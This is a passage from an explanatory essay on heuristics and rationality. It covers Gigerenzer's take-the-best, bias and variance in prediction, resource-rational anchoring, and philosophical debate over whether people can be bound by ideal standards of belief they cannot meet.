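3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, or she doesn't know whether the other does, she chooses the city that has it and stops.
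4. Otherwise she moves to the next most valid cue. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

Suppose someone asks a football fan in 1996 whether Mönchengladbach or Kiel is larger. She has heard of both cities and knows four of the study's nine cues.

| Cue | Validity | Mönchengladbach | Kiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Team in the top football division | 0.87 | yes | no |
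| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | no | yes |

The first cue doesn't distinguish between the cities. The second does, so she answers "Mönchengladbach" without considering the other two cues. She is right, though Mönchengladbach is only slightly larger. If she had counted the cues in favour of each city, she would have chosen Kiel by two to one, and she would also have chosen it if she had weighted each cue by its validity (1.48 against 0.87). But the rule can also mislead her. Using the same four cues, she would choose Leverkusen, which had a top-division team, over Dresden, which had nearly three times as many inhabitants.

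Step 1 is itself a heuristic, called the recognition heuristic. It works only if people are more likely to have heard of larger cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested 26 students in Chicago and found that the German cities the students recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80 per cent of comparisons. Someone who has heard of half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, can use recognition for about half of all pairs and will get 80 per cent of those right. She will get half of the rest right by guessing, for a total of 65 per cent. Someone who has heard of every city but knows nothing more has to guess every time, and gets 50 per cent. This advantage for the person who knows less is called a less-is-more effect. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also report that American students did slightly better on German cities than on American ones.

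To find out what take-the-best gives up, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a computer contest over the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people whose knowledge ranged from having heard of no city to knowing every fact about all of them, and tested each on all 3,403 pairs of cities. The rival methods used every available cue. One was tallying, which counts the cues in each city's favour. Another was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights each cue, allowing for its overlap with the others, and adds up the results.

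Averaged over all the simulated people, many of whom knew very little, take-the-best gave the right answer 65.8 per cent of the time, regression 65.7 per cent and tallying 65.6 per cent. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible pieces of information per question. Two other methods, which counted missing features against a city, were right about 62 per cent of the time. Most cities lack most of the features, so these methods often ranked a familiar city below one the person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition step to these two methods, they did as well as the other three.

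A tie with regression is impressive for a rule that stops at the first useful fact. But the researchers had calculated both the regression weights and the cue validities from the 83 cities used in the test. The test therefore measured how well each method fitted known data, while people usually need to judge cases they haven't seen before.

### Fitting old data and predicting new data

A method can fit known data too closely, which statisticians call overfitting. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) illustrate this with curves drawn through a year of temperatures. A fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, missed the recorded temperatures by 5.1 °F on average, while a much more flexible curve, of degree 25, missed by only 4.3 °F. In general, more flexible curves fit the recorded temperatures better. But a flexible curve also bends to follow one mild week in January, which doesn't help predict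 temperatures the following January.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein held a larger contest on twenty real data sets. The topics ranged from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*. The researchers worked out each method's ranking or weights on half of a data set, then tested the method on both halves.

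| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights for all cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the best method on the known data, but it lost nine percentage points on the new data, while take-the-best lost four. Take-the-best's three-point lead on the new data is modest but still remarkable, because the simpler rule used less than a third of the cues.

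Regression is an old method that is prone to overfitting, so beating it may not prove much. Nick Chater and colleagues repeated the city contest with standard machine-learning algorithms, which did just as well as take-the-best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gigerenzer's group then tested heuristics against random forests and support vector machines, which are more powerful machine-learning methods, and found data sets on which the heuristics predicted at least as accurately. That result doesn't show that heuristics usually predict better. However, *Simple Regression Models* (2017) compared methods on 60 data sets and reports that simple ones, such as weighting all cues equally, routinely beat the most advanced regression models, especially when there were few examples to learn from.

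Some of these rules have practical uses. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a procedure that sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. It was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables, and a doctor can apply it without arithmetic. Economists at the Bank of England, working with Gigerenzer's group, found that when data are limited and extreme losses are possible, simple rules did better than complex models at calculating how much capital banks need.

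### Why ignoring information can help

Suppose a baker has run a stall in a new town for two Saturdays and wants to predict how many loaves she will sell next Saturday. Her Saturday sales have a true average of 110 loaves, which she doesn't know, and a standard deviation of 20. She could predict the average of her first two Saturdays, or she could ignore them and predict 100, her rule of thumb for any new stall.

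Her prediction can miss for three reasons. Bias is the gap between the true average and what her method would predict on average, over all the pairs of Saturdays she might have had. Variance measures how much her prediction would change from one pair of Saturdays to another. Noise is the scatter in next Saturday's sales, which no method can remove. If we measure a miss by its square, the three add up:

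expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The formula has no further terms because the chance ups and downs of past Saturdays are independent of next Saturday's and both average zero, so their product also averages zero.

For a single Saturday the scatter is 20² = 400. Averaging two Saturdays halves it to 200, and averaging ten reduces it to 40.

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
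|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two Saturdays | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Always predict 100 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 500 |
| Average of ten Saturdays | 0 | 40 | 400 | 440 |

After two Saturdays the rule of thumb is the better method, even though it is ten loaves too low on average and doesn't use her sales. The two methods are equally accurate after four Saturdays, and from then on she should rely on her sales. The rule's accuracy also depends on the town. If the true average were 130, the squared bias would be 900, and a single Saturday's sales would give a better estimate.

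A researcher who fits a regression to a small sample has to estimate a weight for every cue, and chance variation in the sample distorts all of the weights. To use take-the-best, she needs only the order of the cues, which is less sensitive to this variation. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) make the same point about a rule some companies use, which treats customers as lost after nine months without a purchase. The rule is probably biased, but it has only one number to estimate. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) concluded that a mind can be better off with a toolbox of biased, specialised heuristics.

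In some environments, take-the-best isn't even biased. If four yes-or-no cues have correct weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Adding up all the weights therefore leads to the same choice as stopping at the first cue that separates two cities. Gigerenzer's colleagues Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that when weights fall this steeply, no linear method can beat take-the-best. When the cues are about equally important, stopping at the first one that separates the cities ignores more useful information.

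The formula applies to squared errors. Bias and variance combine differently when an answer is either right or wrong, as with the two cities. A biased estimate of the populations then does no harm as long as it ranks the larger city first. In both cases, the less data people have, the more they can gain from a rule that requires little estimation, provided the rule roughly suits the environment.

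### Small worlds

The baker could in principle collect more data, but Gigerenzer argues that in many situations the ideal method would be unavailable no matter how long a person spent collecting data and calculating. He cites Savage, who in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) restricted the practical use of his theory to what he called small worlds, in which a person can list everything that might happen and what each of her actions would lead to. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or bad, these three actions have six possible results, which are easy to list. Savage thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life this way, and said that people couldn't even plan a picnic like that.

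Gigerenzer describes two kinds of situation that are not small worlds. In the first, which he calls uncertainty, people don't know all the possibilities. A company launching a new product, for example, can't assign probabilities to events nobody has thought of. In the second, which he calls intractability, the possibilities are known but there are too many to work through. A traveller looking for the shortest round trip through 61 towns has more routes to choose from than there are atoms in the universe. Gigerenzer concludes that expected utility and Bayesian updating are tools for small worlds, and heuristics are tools for everything else. He adds that Bayes' rule needs a stable world, in which the past is a reliable guide to the future. A turkey that updates its beliefs every time the farmer feeds it will be most confident that he is kind just before he kills it for Thanksgiving.

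Savage's remark that nobody has the powers needed to plan a picnic by his theory supports only part of this. It is a reason not to attempt the calculation, but it doesn't show that inconsistent plans are as good as consistent ones. A shortest route through the 61 towns exists even if nobody can find it by checking every possibility, and the shorter of two routes is closer to that ideal. Uncertainty is a more serious problem for the ideal standards. If the company can't list what might happen, there may be no plan with the highest expected utility, and "do what an ideal reasoner would do" gives it no guidance.

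### Are heuristics an alternative to Bayesian inference?

Gigerenzer judges heuristics by how often they lead to the right answer, so he still has a standard. He and Goldstein wrote that a good method must be accurate, fast and psychologically realistic, and that these requirements matter more than internal consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that he also needs consistency. His take-the-best heuristic requires a ranking of cues, and nobody could follow a ranking that put football above universities, universities above state capitals, and state capitals above football. The researchers who compare heuristics also rely on probability theory to decide which one performs best.

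Gigerenzer (2008) includes logic and probability in the same toolbox as heuristics, and asks which problems each tool is good for. This position is reasonable, but it gives probability theory two roles. People may be wise to guess the size of a city without using probability theory, but a scientist needs it to show that they guess well.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, connected the two approaches more closely. A Bayesian who has to weigh several cues starts with a prior, her degrees of belief about the right weights before she sees any data. If her prior is very weak, the data alone determine her weights, as in ordinary regression. The stronger her prior, the less the data change those weights. Parpart, Jones and Love proved that, for suitable priors, her choices become those of tallying or take-the-best as the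 strength of the prior grows without limit. In all their simulations, priors of intermediate strength gave the best predictions.

The baker's problem shows why giving information less weight can be better than either ignoring it or relying on it entirely. Suppose that after two Saturdays she predicts the number halfway between her rule of thumb and her average sales. This halves the bias of the rule of thumb, making the squared bias 25, and cuts the variance of the average to a quarter, which is 50. Adding the noise of 400 gives an expected squared error of 475, compared with 500 if she ignores her sales and 600 if she relies on them entirely.

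The early contests therefore compared heuristics with a poor stand-in for the ideal. Ordinary regression treats all possible weights as equally plausible in advance, which is an odd assumption for anyone who knows something about cities. Extra cues did harm in the contests because regression uses them badly when data are scarce, so less-is-more effects don't refute a theorem associated with the statistician I. J. Good. Under that theorem, an ideal reasoner making her own decision can't expect to do worse by looking at free information, although there are exceptions, for instance when other people respond to what she learns.

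Gigerenzer's remarks about stable worlds suggest the reply that people often don't know the right prior. The baker can't tell how far to trust her rule of thumb without some idea of how wrong it might be, and in a changing market she can't learn that from past experience. That is a good reason for her to keep things simple, but she still succeeds because 100 is close to 110. Parpart, Jones and Love think that heuristics in general succeed because they contain strong assumptions that roughly match the environment. Gigerenzer could accept this, since it is close to what he means by ecological rationality.

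### How do people find the right rule?

Gigerenzer's group has never claimed that every simple rule works. *The power of heuristics*, by the economist Jason Collins, quotes a reply in which defenders of the programme say that only some heuristics will perform well in a given environment. Someone then has to explain how people find the ones that do. The baker needs to know whether she is in a town where 100 is a good guess. Someone who uses take-the-best needs to know that football teams are a better guide than universities. Working out the validities from scratch would mean comparing thousands of pairs of cities, so the rule may be quick only because somebody has already done that work.

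The group answers that evolution, experience and other people can do much of this preparation. The ranking also doesn't always have to be good. In the 1996 contest, a version of take-the-best that tried the cues in random order lost only 1.1 percentage points. But across the twenty data sets, the random version lost six points on new data, so knowing the right order can matter a good deal.

There is some evidence that people can tell when a rule will help. The psychologist Rüdiger Pohl asked people about Swiss cities in experiments published in 2006. Recognition is a good guide to a Swiss city's population, with a validity of 0.86, but it is almost useless for judging how far the city is from the centre of the country, where its validity is 0.51. People's answers agreed with the recognition heuristic in 89 per cent of judgements about population and 54 per cent of judgements about distance.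 This suggests that they don't apply recognition blindly, though it is much less clear how they decide when to trust it. The results don't prove that people used the heuristic for population, because those who have heard of a city often know other things about it.

### Accuracy and consistency

Some scholars doubt that the two sides need to be in conflict. The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued in 2002 that Kahneman and Tversky's followers see the glass of human rationality as half empty, while Gigerenzer's see it as half full. Gigerenzer replied in his memoir that the two sides disagree about what is in the glass. The debate continued in 2025 in *Behavioural Public Policy*, which had published the memoir. One proposal was that different disciplines have different concepts of rationality, each useful for its own purposes, and that problems arise when one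 discipline imposes its concept on the others. On this view, coherence is a good benchmark when the risks are known, but fit with the environment is a better one when they are not.

This division helps in choosing a method, but the same judgement can often be tested for both accuracy and consistency, with different results. The version of take-the-best that picks cues at random can lead a person to say that city A is larger than B, B is larger than C, and C is larger than A. In the 1996 contest it was still right 64.7 per cent of the time, while two methods that gave consistent answers, apart from guesses in ties, scored about 62 per cent. Someone who believes that German cities get smaller in alphabetical order is perfectly consistent but will be right only about half the time. Gigerenzer therefore has good grounds for saying that a few inconsistencies may do little harm and that consistency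 is not worth much on its own.

Still, the three judgements about A, B and C rank their populations in a circle, so at least one must be false. Noticing an inconsistency gives a person evidence of error even when she has no other way to check her answers. The same is true of breaches of the conjunction rule, which none of the contests gives anyone a reason to break.

The results matter more for what we can infer about other people. Suppose a friend hears the football fan say that Mönchengladbach is larger than Kiel, and assumes that she has weighed everything she knows. He will conclude that she doesn't know that Kiel is a state capital with a university, or that she thinks these facts hardly matter. He would be wrong either way, because she knows the facts and would have used them if she hadn't already decided based on the football team. Similarly, Ruth may remember the bills and the stove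 and still be unsure about her father, because she thought of how he recognised an old friend last week and considered nothing further.

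## Are biases the best use of a limited mind?

The rules Gigerenzer favours both save effort and predict well. Many other shortcuts lose accuracy, and it is less clear whether people who use them are reasoning badly. Someone who thinks about a question for ten seconds and gets roughly the right answer may have done better, all things considered, than someone who takes an hour to get it exactly right.

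The cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) built a theory on this trade-off in *Resource-rational analysis*. They agree with Kahneman and Tversky that heuristics can cause systematic errors, but they don't think these errors show that people are irrational. They also agree with Gigerenzer that a good procedure has to suit its environment, and they regard their standard as a version of ecological rationality. But Gigerenzer thinks expected utility is a tool for small worlds, whereas Lieder and Griffiths use it everywhere and subtract the cost of thinking.

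### The cost of thinking

Their standard applies to mental procedures and not directly to beliefs. A procedure h is resource-rational if, of all the procedures a person's brain can carry out, it has the highest value of

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

Here u is the value to her of the judgement or decision she reaches. The cost is what she gives up by using her mind for this instead of something else. It depends on how long the procedure takes, how much memory and attention it uses, and how much these would be worth to her elsewhere. E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen when someone with her information uses the procedure in her environment. The procedures a brain can carry out may include counting and recalling examples, but usually not an exact calculation with Bayes' rule.

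Savage's problem about pi shows how resource rationality differs from coherence. Suppose a woman will win $10 if she correctly names a remote digit of pi. A guess is worth $1 on average and takes no time. Computing the digit is worth $10 minus the value of an afternoon's work, so for most people guessing is better. A resource-rational person can therefore remain unsure of the digit, which coherence doesn't allow.

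Computer scientists had already used a similar standard for programs, asking which program is the best that a given machine can run. Unlike logical omniscience, this standard is always achievable, because the best procedure is by definition one the brain can carry out.

### Anchoring as stopping early

The theory's best-developed example is anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had stopped on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number, called the anchor, and adjust from it but stop too soon. Anchors can also come from memory. When asked how long Mars takes to go round the sun, many people start from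 the Earth's 365 days.

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argued that stopping early can be the best thing to do. In their model, a person adjusts her estimate like this:

1. She takes the anchor as her first estimate.
2. She considers a small random change to it.
3. If the new value is more plausible given what she knows, she adopts it. If it is less plausible, she adopts it only some of the time. For example, she adopts a value that is half as plausible on half of the occasions.
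4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until she decides to stop.

If she continued for long enough, the anchor would no longer matter, and each value would come up in proportion to its probability given her knowledge. Statisticians use the same method on computers, often with thousands of repetitions, and usually discard the early values because the starting point still affects them. Each repetition takes the same amount of time but reduces the anchor's influence by less than the one before.

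Suppose that everything a woman knows about planets suggests that Mars takes 685 days to orbit the sun, close to the true figure of 687. Her first guess is 365, so the gap is 320 days. On average, each repetition halves the remaining gap. She loses 1 point for each day of error and 15 points for each repetition.

| Repetitions | Average estimate (days) | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total cost |
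|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| 1 | 525 | 160 | 15 | 175 |
| 2 | 605 | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 645 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 4 | 665 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 5 | 675 | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| 6 | 680 | 5 | 90 | 95 |

For simplicity, the table measures error from 685 days and ignores the random scatter of her estimates. She should stop after four repetitions, when her estimate is still 20 days too close to the anchor. A fifth repetition would reduce her penalty for error by 10 points, but she would lose 15 points for doing it. If she were in a hurry and lost 60 points for each repetition, she should stop after two, at 605 days. If instead she lost 2 points for each day of error, she should go on to five.

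In simulations with a wide range of costs, Lieder and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions was about ten or fewer. They also compared the model with people's average answers to six questions, including the one about Mars and one about the freezing point of vodka. The model's adjustments had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. However, this comparison used only six averages, and the researchers had chosen the cost of a repetition, relative to the cost of error, to fit those same answers.

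They then looked at an experiment in which some people had to remember eight letters while making their estimates. These people adjusted less than the others, and the cost that best fitted their answers was higher (0.31 against 0.18). This makes sense if remembering letters raises the cost of thinking. But any increase in anchoring leads to a higher fitted cost in the model, so the fitted cost would also have risen if the letters had disrupted people's thinking in some other way.

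### Experiments with known costs

A better test is to set the penalties for time and error in advance. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments that did this. Participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave. They knew the timetable, had seen ten earlier departures, and were told when the commuter had reached the stop. They could earn up to 100 points for each prediction and take as long as they liked. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. Each participant played rounds with neither penalty, each penalty alone, and both.

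The first experiment had 24 participants, after the researchers excluded 6 who misunderstood the task. It provided no anchor, so the researchers inferred people's starting points from the pattern of their answers. The second had 43 participants after exclusions. Before each prediction, participants said whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. The table shows how far people moved, on average, from the anchor towards the actual departure time.

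| Condition | First experiment (no anchor given) | Second experiment (anchor given) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Penalty for errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Penalty for time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both penalties | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly, as the theory predicts. The anchors in the second experiment also shifted people's predictions: on average, they predicted a departure about two minutes later after a question about a late time than after one about an early time.

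The percentages exaggerate the bias, because the researchers drew the actual departure times at random from a realistic range, and even a perfect forecaster could not have moved 100 per cent of the way. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the four conditions, because they drew the times the same way in each.

The experiments are good evidence that people trade accuracy for time and that anchoring is not simply beyond their control, but much weaker evidence that people make the best possible trade. Even if people were generally too hasty, we would expect them to take more care when mistakes cost them money. Lieder and colleagues also point out that they tested only two levels of each cost, so people may have been switching between a fast and a slow way of estimating rather than fine-tuning how much they adjusted.

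### Costs chosen after the fact

Outside such experiments, researchers often have to guess how much effort thinking takes. If people stop early, a researcher can infer that thinking takes them a lot of effort, and if they continue, that it takes little. We learn very little from an explanation that can be adjusted in this way to fit any behaviour.

This was a common complaint in the 25 commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev gave the example of people who make too little use of probabilities they have been told. They may misperceive the probabilities but then make the best possible decision, or perceive them more accurately but decide badly, and their choices could look the same either way. Rahnev argued that to show that people are rational, a researcher must fix every number in the model beforehand, and that very few papers do so.

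Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that researchers assume a different limit for each topic, such as time in studies of decisions and effort in studies of language. They proposed using a single limit for every topic, on how much information the mind can carry. Lieder and Griffiths replied that a shortage of time is different from a shortage of memory.

Another reply by Lieder and Griffiths shows how easy it is to find a suitable assumption. Some critics had raised an illusion in which a heavy box feels heavier by itself than together with two light ones, although the three must weigh more together. Lieder and Griffiths suggested that people expect objects to have a size and density between those of the single box and those of the three boxes together. They showed that a person who combined these expectations with what she felt could judge the single box to be heavier.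 This explanation may be right, but they offered no measurements of what people expect.

Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this danger and recommend measuring people's limits separately, for instance with tests of memory or processing speed. Where this is impossible, they say, researchers should judge a model by how well it predicts findings not used to build it. They also say that a procedure can't serve as a standard for human reasoning until researchers have measured those limits.

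Some research has come closer to meeting these demands. In one series of studies, Lieder, Griffiths and others had people choose between bets whose payoffs were hidden until they clicked on them. The researchers used a computer to work out the best procedure for small stakes when one outcome was much more likely than the rest. The procedure was to check what each bet pays if the likely outcome occurs and take the first bet that pays enough, a heuristic that nobody had described before. In a follow-up experiment, people used it for the kind of problem it was best for.

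The criticism that rational explanations of bias are unfalsifiable applies to some of them but not to the theory as a whole. Nobody can test the claim that people anchor because thinking takes time and effort without specifying how much. But the prediction that people will adjust less from an anchor when they lose 30 points per second could have turned out to be false.

### Finding and making the best trade-off

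Working out the best trade-off may itself be too hard. If the woman estimating Mars's orbit had to compare every possible way of thinking before she started, she would use far more effort than she could save, and she would also have to decide how to make the comparison. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't make this comparison, because evolution, experience and other people have already given them procedures that work well.

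Gigerenzer's group gives much the same answer about the adaptive toolbox, and it is most convincing for familiar tasks. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that people need relevant experience to learn good procedures, and that their own approach is hard to apply to rare situations. If Ruth has never watched anyone's memory fail, she has had no chance to learn how much thought to give a burnt pan.

Rahnev added that researchers can't work out the best trade-off either, because they would have to describe every environment that had shaped a person and her ancestors. Lieder and Griffiths agree that their method could never prove that people are resource-rational, but say they assume rationality only to generate hypotheses about how the mind works. However, they also suggest that people may turn out to be much more rational than psychologists had thought, so critics understandably took their article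 as a defence of human reasoning.

When researchers have been able to calculate the best trade-off between good decisions and time, people have often come fairly close to it. Lieder and Griffiths report that in one set of planning tasks people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance, although they used the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. In other experiments, people watch moving dots and judge whether more of them are going left or right. They tend to watch for too long and would earn more if they decided sooner, which is the opposite of the usual complaint that people think too little.

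The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed to more serious failures. People drive drunk, die while taking selfies, and forget to open their parachutes. It is hard to believe that these people made the best trade-off between effort and safety. Lieder and Griffiths replied that we should judge a procedure by its average results over all the situations a person might face. Even someone with an excellent rule for when to stop thinking will occasionally stop too soon. They also suggested that human memory may suit the needs of our ancestors, who had to find their way and remember one another but never had to learn a ten-digit number.

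The point about averages is correct and may apply to the parachutist, but it is a poor defence of someone who drives drunk every weekend. The point about ancestors makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can measure how much effort thinking took in the distant past. It also changes the question, because a way of thinking that served a hunter well thousands of years ago may not be the best use of a driver's mind today.

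### Judging the belief and the person

Lieder and Griffiths propose that psychologists call something a cognitive bias only if it departs from resource rationality, not merely because it breaks the laws of probability. On this definition, the woman who stops at 665 days has no bias, even though her estimate is wrong and too close to an irrelevant number.

Her estimates can also contradict each other. Suppose someone had first asked her whether Mars takes more or less than 1,005 days, and she had started from that number. The gap would again have been 320 days, and after four repetitions she would have reached 705. With the same knowledge and procedure, her answer would have been 40 days higher. A person can therefore think in the best way available to her and end up with beliefs that are false and inconsistent.

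The philosopher Matteo Colombo asked why anyone ought to be resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths answered that the standard gets its authority from expected utility, because a resource-rational mind achieves as much of what a person values as her abilities allow. This is a good reason not to blame the woman for her estimate, since thinking longer about Mars may take time from things she values more, but it is no reason to believe the estimate.

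Ruth may have gone through something similar. She started out believing that her father's memory was fine, as it had always been, and each incident moved her a little way from that belief before she had to get on with her week. If so, her doubt doesn't have to mean she was thinking carelessly.

How much this excuses Ruth depends on what is at stake. Lieder and Griffiths stress that when accuracy matters enough, a resource-rational person will think long and hard, because relying on a quick heuristic would be irrational. A man who lets pans boil dry could set fire to his house, so Ruth had good reason to keep thinking. Her sister might fairly blame her for stopping so soon. But if Ruth did stop there, her sister is wrong to insist that Ruth must already know.

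## Can people be bound by standards they cannot fully meet?

In Savage's example, a person betting on a remote digit of pi must compute that digit to be fully coherent, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He also wrote, in the passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some departures from his theory are inevitable and "some even laudable".

Some digits are out of reach at any price. Nobody has a computer that could find the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ of pi. A woman who gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10 per cent has done something sensible, but she is still incoherent, because nine of the ten possibilities contradict the definition of pi, which she accepts. It seems odd to tell her that she ought to be certain. The objection can take the form of an argument:

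1. If a person ought to have beliefs of a certain kind, she can have them.
2. No human can believe everything that follows logically from what she believes.
3. Therefore, it is not true that humans ought to believe everything that follows logically from what they believe.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep logical omniscience as a standard for humans has to reject a premise or show that the argument is about a different kind of "ought". A similar argument applies to coherence, which requires certainty about every mathematical truth a person considers. Neither argument covers Savage's own bet, because the woman could compute the digit. Doing so would waste an afternoon, which resource-rational theories count against computing it.

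Much of the appeal of the principle that "ought implies can" comes from ethics. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth is standing beside him. Beth has no duty to lift the truck, because she can't, though she may have a duty to phone for help. The philosopher Paul Thagard wanted to treat reasoning the same way, and said that its principles should not demand more than human psychology allows.

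The principle that "ought" implies "can" is less convincing for beliefs. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued that a person's evidence can support a belief she is unable to form. Suppose Belinda's son is on trial, and the evidence of his guilt is strong but so disturbing that she can't assess it. Many people would still say she ought to believe he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also mentioned grades that most students can't get and artistic standards that no normal person can meet. These comparisons are weaker, because a teacher who gave an A only to students who proved 0 = 1 would be unreasonable. Bradley argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that the meaning of "ought" varies with context, so the principle can seem compelling yet be false in many contexts. If so, the first premise needs a defence specific to belief.

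### Lowering the standard

Someone who accepts the argument can look for a standard that people can meet. Cherniak proposed that a person with inconsistent beliefs must sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that this standard was too weak, since a man who removed a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays would meet it. Cherniak also worked on an account of which inferences are feasible for humans given how memory works, so that a person must infer more from information she can easily recall.

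Statisticians have tried to accommodate doubts about mathematics within probability theory. I. J. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but won't reveal it. A coherent person can be unsure what the accomplice knows, but this changes what she is unsure about. Another proposal is to count an outcome as possible until the person has worked out that it isn't. On that rule, the woman may give each digit a probability of 10 per cent until she does the computation. The problem is similar to Appiah's, because the rule never requires someone who does no computations to rule anything out.

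A standard of reasoning is a poor one if people can always meet it by thinking less. Many philosophers therefore keep the ideal standard and argue about what it means for that standard to apply to humans.

### Standards that evaluate without commanding

As Steinberger pointed out, people can still use an unreachable standard to evaluate beliefs. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, holds that philosophers can defend studying unreachable ideals despite human limits. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, gives a detailed account of how such ideals can apply to people who cannot fully meet them.

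Carr starts from a standard theory in linguistics, on which a person ought to do the best thing possible in the circumstances. What she ought to do depends on how her options are ranked and on which facts the speaker treats as fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at six, but it is 5:40 and she is an hour away. It is true that she ought to return them by six, and also true that she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements rely on the library's rules, but a speaker who makes the second also treats Kerry's distance from the library as fixed.

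Carr thinks the "ought" of rational belief works the same way. A person ought never to forget her evidence, but if she does forget some, her beliefs ought to fit what she remembers. A speaker ignores the limits of human memory when making the first statement and takes them into account when making the second. The ideal standard therefore applies to actual people even though they don't meet it.

On this account, the argument about omniscience proves less than it seems to. If the speaker holds human limits fixed, the conclusion is true: it's false that anyone ought to know the remote digit of pi. If she doesn't hold them fixed, she can't use them to show that the woman "can't" know it. Someone who holds the limits fixed in the second premise but ignores them in the conclusion is reading the conclusion as a different claim from the one the argument supports.

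Carr also considers the complaint that a standard everyone fails is pointless because it doesn't separate a careful thinker from a conspiracy theorist. She replies that a library has rules for people who have already broken its rules. They must pay their fines, and if they don't, they must answer calls from the collection agency. There can likewise be a next-best way to think for those who can't manage the best one. The economist Amartya Sen raised a related doubt about ideal theories of justice, pointing out that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. Carr answers that only the ideal is independent of human convention, so a philosopher who wants to understand what makes beliefs rational has to study it. That is a good reason for philosophers, but someone choosing between two imperfect ways of thinking needs the part of the ranking that Carr regards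 as conventional.

Christensen was more worried about a problem that even a perfect reasoner would face. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem correctly and then learns that she has probably taken a drug that makes people err in their proofs while feeling fine. Coherence requires her to stay certain of the theorem, but what she has learned about herself seems an excellent reason to doubt it. The ideal of logical omniscience may therefore conflict with the ideal of taking all one's evidence seriously.

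### Faults and excuses

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds people to a strict standard but allows that they can have a good excuse for breaking it. He distinguishes between justifying a belief and excusing it. His standard is that people should believe only what they know. For example, a traveller glances at a normally reliable station clock that stopped an hour ago, and believes that it is three o'clock. She doesn't know that it is three, so her belief breaks the standard, but she has a good excuse.

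This seems to fit the case of the woman and the digit, since she could say that no computer is powerful enough to find it. But calling this an excuse gives her too little credit. She has handled the question about as well as anyone could, whereas a man who is certain that the digit is 7 because 7 is his lucky number has handled it badly, even though neither of them could have computed it. Williamson can distinguish careful travellers from careless ones by asking what someone who reliably meets the standard would have done in their place. That test doesn't help when the standard is logical omniscience, because a person who reliably believed every consequence of her beliefs would already know the digit.

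It is also hard to say which limits excuse people. We generally excuse people for limited memory, speed and computing power. We don't excuse them in the same way for delusions, unreliable heuristics, or overrating their own driving. Carr looks for a principle behind this division and doesn't find one. Many biases are as widespread as the excusable limits, so universality doesn't explain the difference. People can reduce their biases, but they can also improve their memory with mnemonics and their logic with practice, so the ability to improve doesn't explain it either. She concludes that the line is blurry and that people could have drawn it elsewhere.

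Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, suggests that we hold a person's cognitive architecture fixed and judge everything else. Cognitive scientists use "architecture" for the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks, as distinct from the particular beliefs and procedures a person has at the moment. The capacity of her working memory is part of the architecture, for example, but its current contents are not. A person then has an excuse for being unable to remember fifty numbers at once, but not automatically for forgetting her partner's birthday.

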